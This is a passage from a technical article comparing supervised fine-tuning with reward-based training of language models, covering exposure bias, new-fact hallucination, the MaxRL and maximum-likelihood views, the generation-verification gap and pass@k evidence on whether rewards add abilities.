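Even when demonstrations are enough in principle, the learner may need far more of them than it would need yes-or-no verdicts. Hanneke and colleagues show that when each question has at most two correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed to reach an error rate $\varepsilon$ can grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, while the learner needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ verdicts. For an error rate of 1%, that is roughly 10,000 demonstrations against 100 verdicts, ignoring constants and logarithms. These figures are for the worst case, in which the demonstrator's choices are as unhelpful as possible. Experts who write gold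 answers may share a preference for one method of solution and so unintentionally leave the model without evidence about the others.

### Training on someone else's text

During SFT the model always continues the gold answer's text, but in use it has to continue its own. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) therefore classes SFT as off-policy learning, meaning learning from responses the current model did not produce. An early mistake may lead the model into a kind of text absent from its training data, where further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias. If every token had a 0.1% chance of an error that the model could never repair, a 1,000-token response would go wrong 63% of the time.

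Such arithmetic suggests that long responses need many more gold answers than short ones. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this need not be so. The older theory allowed the imitator's shortfall, compared with the expert, to grow with the length $H$ of the task. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, their new bound is of the order of

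$$\frac{\log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The length has dropped out. This happens because the SFT loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, which gives the log-probability of the whole response. A model that keeps the total low must therefore stay close to the expert over complete responses, and not merely from one token to the next. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitators fell no further behind the expert when the task was longer.

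The bound assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is, that the same parameters predict every step, and that one of the possible models matches the expert exactly. The last assumption is the least realistic. It can fail, for example, when a small model imitates a much larger one. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors can then grow with the length of the task, and that every training objective built by adding up losses on single tokens has this weakness. Better methods exist in principle, but the paper also shows that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth entirely for one simple class of models.

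Measurements on a real model give the argument some support. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) ran SFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with programming problems and solutions, then compared statistics of the text it generated with those of the reference solutions. The difference grew with the length of the text. But RLVR, which trains on the model's own text, made the difference larger than it was before any fine-tuning, and still raised the share of programs that passed their tests. This kind of drift therefore can't be the main limit on accuracy.

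Jelassi and colleagues also tried a method that trains on the model's own text without a checker. The model writes eight-token continuations and gets a higher score when their statistics resemble those of the reference solution. On a standard programming test, this method matched or beat RLVR. Distillation on the student model's own responses needs no checker either. NVIDIA used it for Nemotron 3.5 Super, and *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies it to compressed models. Exposure bias is therefore a good reason to train a model on its own text, but doing so doesn't require rewards.

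### Facts the model does not have

The fifth argument comes from John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and Goldberg considers it the most important. A gold answer may contain a fact that the model did not pick up in pretraining. It does little harm if SFT makes the model memorise that one fact, but if the model generalises from the example, it learns to state facts for which it has no basis. Developers can't easily avoid such examples, because they don't know exactly which facts the model has picked up. Goldberg expects the same problem when the gold answers come from another model, because that model will have picked up different facts.

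Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim with Google's PaLM 2-S model and short factual questions. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. If none was correct, as happened for 36% of the questions, they counted the fact as unknown to the model. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts.

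The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. In the most extreme case, Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts, for 50 passes through the data. Accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% early in this training to 55.8% at the end. A possible mechanism, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) takes from earlier research, is that the names in a newly learned fact become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

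The effect Schulman described is therefore real, but developers can largely prevent it. With mixed training sets, the unknown facts had almost no effect on accuracy when training stopped after five to ten passes. Removing those facts from the data also worked, but this requires the developer to sample the model's answers and compare them with a key, which are the first two steps of RLVR.

Rewards alone don't solve the problem. Goldberg expected made-up answers to get low scores in the long run, which would teach the model to rely on what it knows or to abstain. But with rewards of 1 and 0, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing is better whenever the guess might be right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary reward training on mathematics could reduce how often models declined unanswerable questions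 by more than 80%. They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" was rewarded. One 7-billion-parameter model trained this way declined 90% of the unanswerable test problems, compared with 2% after ordinary training, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model specialised in mathematics hardly changed.

Another remedy is to change the rewards. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the guess is more likely to be right than wrong. Experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining. Moderate values cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. As Goldberg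 had foreseen, a model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so some SFT on examples of abstaining may have to come first.

### The gradients side by side

A single training update shows more exactly where the methods differ. The gradient $\nabla$ of a quantity is the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases it fastest. For a question $x$ with gold answer $y^*$, SFT follows

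$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Reinforcement learning in its plainest form, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, follows the gradient of $p$, the probability that the model's response passes the checker. This can be rewritten as

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \text{ is correct} \,\big]$$

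Both methods raise the log-probability of a text. SFT does this for a labelled text that somebody else supplied, while RLVR does it for the model's own text when that text is correct. The factor $p$ appears because only a fraction $p$ of the model's attempts pass.

Failed responses have a reward of 0 and drop out of the formula. In practice, a baseline gives them negative advantages, as in the worked example for GRPO. Subtracting an ordinary baseline makes the updates less noisy but, on freshly sampled responses, doesn't change their average direction. With or without a baseline, the model moves away from wrong responses, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and raising the total for correct ones lowers the total for the rest.

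The filtered form of SFT mentioned under the cost argument uses the SFT loss but, like RLVR, trains the model on its own correct responses. If the developer keeps every response that passes the check, the first update points in the same average direction as plain reinforcement learning. The methods then diverge because RLVR collects new responses after every update, while filtered SFT keeps using the original collection, so the model is soon imitating an earlier version of itself. If the developer also replaced the filtered responses after every update, the method would be plain reinforcement learning.

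This intermediate method already addresses several of the arguments against imitation. It removes the mistakes that the checker catches, keeps the model's own wording, and adds few facts that the model could not already state. But it does not continually check the model's current attempts.

### Reinforcement learning as approximate maximum likelihood

A developer who filters must also decide how much each problem counts. Keeping one success per problem gives hard and easy problems the same weight, while keeping every success gives most of the weight to the easy ones, where successes are common. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a similar choice separates reinforcement learning from maximum likelihood.

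Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $p$, averaged over all problems. One can also treat "the response is correct" as the observed data and apply maximum likelihood to that, which means maximising the average of $\log p$. The two gradients have a simple relation:

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\, \nabla p$$

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, maximum likelihood multiplies $\nabla p$ by 100, and reinforcement learning multiplies it by 1. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, the multipliers are 1.11 and 1.

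The paper goes on to write $\log p$ as an infinite series:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. Taking the gradient of both sides gives

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k$$

The first term is the gradient of pass@1, which is $\nabla p$. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only this term. The $k$-th term equals $(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$, so at a success rate of 1% the multipliers are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, and they add up to 100. At 90% they are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the first term is most of the sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning is therefore close to maximum likelihood on easy problems but far from it on hard ones.

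The proposed method, MaxRL, restores some of the missing terms by changing one divisor. If $K$ of $N$ responses to a problem pass, ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the gradients of the successful responses and divides by $N$, while MaxRL divides by $K$. A single success among 16 responses then has a weight of 1 instead of 1/16. On average, this reproduces the first $N$ terms of the series. More samples per problem give ordinary reinforcement learning a more precise estimate of the same gradient, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to maximum likelihood.

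The table shows how much each objective multiplies $\nabla p$.

| Success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO | MaxRL, first 16 terms | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to hard problems, though less than maximum likelihood does. It also gives just as much extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves, which maximum likelihood does not do.

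Experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. In image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison, MaxRL came close to it with enough samples, while ordinary reinforcement learning made hardly any progress from a low starting accuracy. In a maze task, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than an ordinary reinforcement learning method with 128. When language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main tests, and its advantage was clearest when the models could make many attempts. On a small fixed set of school problems, MaxRL was slower at first and took about 30 passes through the data to overtake the other methods.

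A larger weight can't help with a problem the model never solves, because there is no successful response to apply it to. Maximum likelihood also isn't always the best choice. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, studies a family of objectives that multiply $\nabla p$ by $p^{-\gamma}$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood. Larger values favour hard problems more, but they also make updates noisier, because the updates then depend heavily on a few lucky successes. Zheng concludes from a mathematical analysis that the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, on how easily training can change the model's success rate on each problem, and on the measure the developer will use to judge the model.

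### The reasoning trace as a missing label

Maximum likelihood can thus describe both SFT and an idealised form of reward training. The difference lies in what counts as the data. A gold answer specifies the reasoning trace as well as the final result, while an answer key specifies only the result. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity such as the trace a latent variable, and the standard way to deal with it is to sum over all the values it could take. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to language models. If $c$ is a trace and $a^*$ is the answer key, the quantity to maximise is

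$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \log \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

The sum covers too many traces to calculate, so Tang and colleagues maximise a lower bound, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$ over traces that the model generates. The gradient of this bound has two parts. One is a reinforcement learning update, in which the reward for a trace is the log-probability of the answer key given that trace. The other is an SFT update, which makes the key more probable given the trace. Without a trace, only the SFT update remains, and the model is trained on the answer key alone.

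Suppose the model is equally likely to write either of two traces for the baker's problem, whose key is 30. After a sound calculation, it gives "30" a probability of 0.9, and after a muddled one, 0.01. The rewards are ln 0.9 = −0.11 and ln 0.01 = −4.61, so the update favours the sound calculation, although no program has compared anything with the key. The probability of "30" over both traces is 0.455, and its logarithm is −0.79. The lower bound on that logarithm is the average of the two rewards, −2.36, so the bound can be quite loose. Tang and colleagues tighten it by averaging the answer's probability over several traces before taking the logarithm.

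On mathematics problems with short answers, their method did as well as RLVR. It also works for long proofs, which a simple program can't check. There it did better than SFT, but the only measure was the probability the model gave to the reference proofs, which is weak evidence that its own proofs would be correct.

The sum over traces also connects this method to MaxRL. If the final answer follows mechanically from the trace, as when a program extracts the last number, then $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$ is 1 for traces that lead to $a^*$ and 0 for all others. The sum is then the total probability of successful traces, or the success rate $p$. SFT maximises the likelihood of one particular route to the answer, while MaxRL approximates the likelihood of reaching it by any route. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of that approximation. Under idealised conditions, reinforcement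 learning from human preferences is also equivalent to maximum likelihood. Reward training therefore stops maximising the likelihood of the labelled text but remains connected to maximum likelihood.

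## The view that a simple checker narrows the search

Training on human preferences usually involves fitting a reward model first, although DPO could fit the language model to people's comparisons directly. Using a reward model tends to give a better language model, and Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is because a checker, such as a reward model, is often simpler than the behaviour it rewards and so takes less data to learn. Reinforcement learning then returns only policies that are optimal for a simple checker.

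Training through a reward model looks wasteful because processing data can't add information (the data processing inequality). A reward model can hold no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on. Sampling new responses from the language model adds no human judgement either, because the reward model labels them. If training treats each gold answer as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one, then with a linear loss the average update is provably the same as in SFT, despite the extra sampling.

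However, the inequality ignores the effort of extracting information. A sudoku's clues determine its solution, but the solution is more useful than the clues to someone who can't solve the puzzle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) argues that computation can create information for learners with limited computing power. This removes the paradox but doesn't explain what the computation in reinforcement learning achieves.

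### When both routes give the same model

Swamy and colleagues begin with conditions under which the detour makes no difference. They assume that the probability of a person preferring response $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The direct route uses the language model's own log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, as the score. It searches the set $\Pi$ of possible policies for the one that makes the observed comparisons most probable, $\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$. The detour first searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward models for the best score $\hat r$, and then solves

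$$\hat\pi_{\text{RL}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + H(\pi)$$

where the entropy $H(\pi)$ is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its probability. The theorem is that if $\mathcal{R}$ contains exactly the scores $\log \pi$ for $\pi$ in $\Pi$, and both searches find their true optimum, then $\hat\pi_{\text{RL}} = \hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$.

Both routes fit the same functions to the same comparisons, so they find the same score, $\hat r = \log \hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}$. Substituting this into the second formula turns the quantity to maximise into $-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_{\text{MLE}})$, which reaches its maximum of zero only when the two policies are equal. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and people prefer A in three comparisons out of four. The best reward model scores A higher by ln 3, and reinforcement learning on that score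 gives A a probability of 0.75, as does the direct route.

Exact optimisation matters because reinforcement learning that stops early falls short of the policy its reward model favours. The two sets must match because otherwise one route can represent preferences that the other cannot. With a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the theorem also requires the best of all possible policies to lie within $\Pi$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out what happens with unlimited data when the models can't represent everything.

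| Reward model can represent the true reward | Language model can represent the best policy | Better route |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal |
| Yes | No | Reward model and reinforcement learning, or equal |
| No | Yes | DPO, or equal |
| No | No | Equal if both represent the same scores, otherwise either |

A detour through a reward model is therefore no advantage in itself. It can even do harm if the reward model is too weak.

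### The summarisation experiment

Swamy and colleagues then compared the routes under conditions close to those of the theorem. They used Pythia, a family of openly released models, to summarise forum posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, was trained on the same comparisons, and had one extra layer to produce a score. Both routes used the DPO loss with the same settings. Offline training used the original pairs of responses. For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked became the new pair.

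*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to ones written by people:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online, starting from SFT | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online, starting from the offline model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, online training beat offline training by 6.4 percentage points with the same number of updates. The test used 600 posts, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points for a single run, and the figures cover three runs. Online training also did better when Swamy and colleagues calculated the training objective instead of using GPT-4o as the judge, so a quirk in GPT-4o's judgments is unlikely to explain the gap.

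However, the online method was a modest form of reinforcement learning, because the model wrote its summaries once, before training, rather than writing new ones after each update. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a single round of relabelling with a reward model.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues argue against the idea that a model's own responses are simply better training material. The labels come from a reward model that learned from the old data, and one could in principle calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything. This is the information argument again, and it is weak when applied to a learner with limited computing power.

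They tested a more specific version, in which redundant examples save computation, much as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier. Adding the prompts from the SFT data nearly tripled the online training set, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. More prompts evidently add little beyond the original 93,000 or so. The first set of fresh responses could still have made learning easier.

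Offline training also gives less control over how far the model moves from its reference model, because the data contain only some of the responses the model might write. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap between offline and online training. But in two earlier studies, which some of them co-wrote, adding the missing penalty for moving away from the reference model to DPO closed only part of that gap.

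Reward models might instead benefit more from varied data. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set of comparisons, using only summaries from the SFT model, labeled by GPT-4o. The offline model reached 56.8%, and a round of online training still raised this to 65.2%.

The remaining explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They do, but they were already better on familiar ones, and that advantage needs an explanation too. On held-out comparisons, the smaller reward model reached a likelihood of 0.593. The same network reached 0.567 when its score had to be the log-probability of the response, and 0.526 when trained with DPO.

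Swamy and colleagues also doubt that the argument from compounding errors applies to language models, because a language model can't delete a token it has written, whereas a robot that practises can learn to recover from its mistakes. Their reasoning is convincing for summaries of at most 53 tokens, but less so for long reasoning traces, in which a model can write that a step was wrong and try another.

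### A short rule and a long solver

Swamy and colleagues base their own explanation on the generation-verification gap, which Wei's verifier's law describes informally. They define the gap using circuits, which are networks of elementary operations. A task has a gap if computing the reward takes a circuit of lower depth than computing the best policy, where depth is the number of operations that must follow one another. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, a computer can check solutions to some problems quickly but cannot find them quickly.

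In one small puzzle, the task is to choose some of the numbers 11, 18, 25, 37, 46 and 52 so that they add up to 100. The checker adds the chosen numbers and compares the total with 100, and the same rule works for any list. Of the 64 possible selections, only 11 + 37 + 52 and 11 + 18 + 25 + 46 pass. A model that writes its selection in increasing order must therefore begin with 11. If it begins with 18, every continuation fails, although this cannot be seen from 18 alone. A program that tries every selection is short but takes many steps to run, so depth is a better measure here than program length.

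In general, the best policy must rate each token by all the responses that could follow it. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token, this rating is

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} \exp r(y)$$

The checker only has to compute $r(y)$ for one finished response, so policies and reward models can differ greatly in complexity even when they correspond one to one.

The difference affects how much data a learner needs. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 simple rules for the puzzle, such as "the total is 100" or "the selection includes the largest number", and each comparison eliminates half of the wrong ones. It can identify the rule after about ten comparisons. It must still search for selections that pass, but this takes computation and no further comparisons. Another learner memorises a solution for each of 100 lists. It must choose among $64^{100}$ possibilities,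 or 600 bits, and a comparison supplies at most one bit, so it needs at least 600 comparisons. Real models generalise from one list to another, so the true difference would be smaller.

There is a complication, since the reward model and the policy in the experiment were networks of nearly the same size and had about the same number of possible settings. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. Training then effectively selects from a smaller set of simple reward models, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}}$. A second theorem shows that reinforcement learning on the best of these gives

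$$\hat\pi_{\text{RL}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})} \; \log P(\text{comparisons} \mid \pi)$$

where $\Pi(\mathcal{R}_{\text{sim}})$ contains only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. The language model must be able to represent all of them. This is still maximum likelihood, but over fewer candidates. Swamy and colleagues, who presented the final version at the ICLR conference in 2026, conclude that the detour therefore requires less data.

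Shi and colleagues prove that a simple reward can reduce the data needed, in a simplified setting where responses have two tokens. If the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, the error of a reward model fitted to $n$ comparisons can fall to about $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error stays at about $d/n$ once $n$ is large. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, and ignoring constants, the reward model needs about a third as many comparisons as DPO. It reaches the faster rate only with a fitting method that takes a lot of computation, and the proven rate for an efficient method is slower. In small experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the researchers also found that ordinary reward models did better than DPO when data were scarce.

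A simple checker can also help a model learn from gold answers. Joshi and colleagues show that a single checker is consistent with a huge number of demonstrators. If each of ten questions has three correct answers, a demonstrator could choose evenly from any of the seven nonempty subsets of those answers on each question, which makes $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible demonstrators. Their voting algorithm uses no rewards and needs to learn only the checker. But it keeps a vote for every candidate checker, and if the candidates are networks with $N$ 32-bit parameters, there can be up to $2^{32N}$ of them. Reinforcement learning may therefore be the practical way to use a simple checker, though it isn't the only way in principle.

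### Experiments that remove the gap

Swamy and colleagues first looked for signs that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A larger reward model hardly improved the result, but a larger summarising model did.

They then predicted that online training would lose its advantage on tasks where writing an answer is no harder than checking it. One such task was to summarise each post in two words, which leaves little to plan. The offline model won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online training raised this to only 23.2%. For full summaries, the same step added 9.6 points.

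For the other task, they made the reward more complicated. ROUGE-L measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a reference summary that the model never sees. A perfect checker would need to contain every reference summary, and anyone with that list could copy from it. The offline model scored 0.354, and 0.352 after online training. A second offline pass reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

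Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word responses also leave less room for fresh samples to differ from old ones. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been poor because it had to predict the contents of a hidden text. If the view is right, the gap should also disappear with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the policy directly. But the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points with smaller and smaller shares of the summarisation data. Swamy and colleagues reply that even the full set is probably far too small to close it.

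Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can learn to check answers without learning to write them. This more directly challenges the claim that a language model makes a poor checker because it must also learn to write the answers. A model can score every correct response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while raising the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ scales the score. With $\delta$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the model started with a one in a billion chance of writing a correct response, its chance would rise to at most about one in seven million.

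Razin and colleagues tested this on routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check and believed to be hard to find. A language model that used its own probabilities as scores picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the language model could not write any valid routes. They instead attribute the usual weakness of such scores to their dependence on exact wording. Raising the score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase, and may even lower it.

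The difference between 0.593 and 0.567 on held-out comparisons may come from wording, which weakens one piece of evidence for the simple-checker explanation but doesn't refute the explanation as a whole. A model that ranks routes almost perfectly but can't write one still needs something like reinforcement learning to turn that ability into answers.

### When the checker is given

All of these summarisation experiments used learned reward models. Swamy and colleagues say only that analogous arguments can be made for RLVR, and their more detailed remark concerns a reward model learned from a checker's verdicts. In RLVR the developer normally has the checker from the start, so the developer does not need data to learn it, and the candidates narrow at once to the policies that are optimal for the true checker. The original puzzle is also much weaker in this case, because a set of program tests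 can provide information about a new response that no earlier example contained.

However, simplicity means different things for different checkers. The number puzzle's rule works for any list, and Lean's rules work for any proof. An answer key in mathematics is closer to the ROUGE-L case, since it is a list of hidden results that anyone who had it could copy. It would be hard to train a reward model to learn such a list and apply it to new questions. The developer avoids this problem by supplying the key, but then the simplicity of comparing two numbers does little to explain why the model should do better on questions outside the list.

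An experiment with exact checks suggests that training on fresh responses helps even when the model doesn't have to learn a checker. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with answer keys. Its accuracy on a test of 500 problems was 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline DPO, 58.7% after online DPO and 58.1% after GRPO. Generating new responses only once every 100 updates worked just as well, at 58.9%. The same program judged all the responses, so the difficulty of learning a checker can't explain the gap between offline and online training. One likely reason for the gap is that when the starting model always fails a question, offline training has no correct response to compare with the wrong ones, whereas an improved model may later solve the question.

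A theoretical argument also supports rewards without assuming that checking is easier to learn. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman et al., 2025) compares learning from $n$ correct gold answers with learning from verdicts on $n$ of the model's own responses. The reward is higher the sooner a response reaches the solution within a budget of $H$ tokens. If correct solutions vary widely in length, imitation can fall short of the best nearby policy by about $H/\sqrt{n}$, because the learner also copies the long ones. A method that uses verdicts falls short by about $H/(c\,n)$, where $c$ is the probability that the original model writes a response clearly better than its own average.

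With 1,000 tokens, 10,000 examples and $c$ = 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is 10 for imitation and 0.2 for verdicts, out of a maximum reward of about 1,000. If $c$ is 0.01, the shortfall for verdicts rises to 10, the same as for imitation. Setlur and colleagues found that common pretrained models met their conditions on mathematics problems, where a method with a checker outperformed imitation. In this account, the benefit of rewards depends more on what the model can already do before reinforcement learning than on how simple the checker is.

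## The view that rewards only strengthen existing abilities

Sceptics accept that rewards raise test scores but doubt that they teach a model anything new. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that the model itself has written and makes them more probable, so it can't reward a solution that the model never writes. On this view, pretraining and SFT supply the abilities, and RLVR only makes the model use them more reliably.

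### When every attempt fails

When a model's success rate is 1%, about 92% of GRPO's groups of 8 responses contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 30%, only about 6% of groups contain none. Sampling more responses helps only up to a point. With groups of 64, about 53% still contain no success at a rate of 1%, and more than 99% contain none at a rate of 0.01%. Yan, Schwing and Wang note in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) that algorithms which keep sampling until they find a success can triple the computation on average.

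This is the main reason SFT comes first. If training on gold answers raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the same number of samples gives about twelve times as many useful groups. SFT isn't the only way to reach a workable success rate, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached one without it.

The calculation applies to one question at one point in training. The same parameters produce the answers to all questions, so learning from easier questions may raise the success rate on a harder one before the model has received any reward for it. The sceptics' case therefore depends on how often this happens.

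### One attempt against many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they started from a pretrained model without SFT, which they call the base model.

The RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

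A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. A base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Its pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through one training run on 2,000 competition problems, with another 821 held back for testing:

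| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

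The problems that each model solved also support this view. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a check on two problems, the base model also assigned fairly high probabilities to the RLVR model's responses. By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training on its reasoning traces, did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

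Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve. They suggested better exploration and tasks with several rounds of feedback as ways past this limit, and did not claim that all reinforcement learning must have it. Sampling 32 responses per question in training instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

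Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the traces behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. Six problems are too few to settle whether lucky guesses explain the AIME results.

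Wen, Liu and colleagues ran the check on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026). Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a success only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. A smaller language model judged each trace several times, and the researchers inspected doubtful cases themselves. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RLVR on 17,000 mathematics problems.

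On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up, but on the stricter measure the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On easier tests, the base model could already reason its way to most answers, and on Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the RLVR training data, which had only whole-number answers and no physics.

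Program tests are much harder to pass by luck, so programming gives a cleaner comparison. Wen and colleagues found that RLVR raised pass@k on most versions of a standard programming test, even at large k. Their model had already been distilled from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite with other programming models, so the result evidently depends on the training recipe and the choice of problems.

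Wen and colleagues also explain why checking the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that flawed reasoning does. Suppose $\alpha$ = 0.9, $\beta$ = 0.1, and 20% of reasoning traces are sound. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the standard deviation is 0.439. In a large group, a sound trace has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.439, or about +1.46, and a flawed one about −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If pretraining has left the model with a flawed way of reasoning that happens to produce right answers, training can strengthen it.

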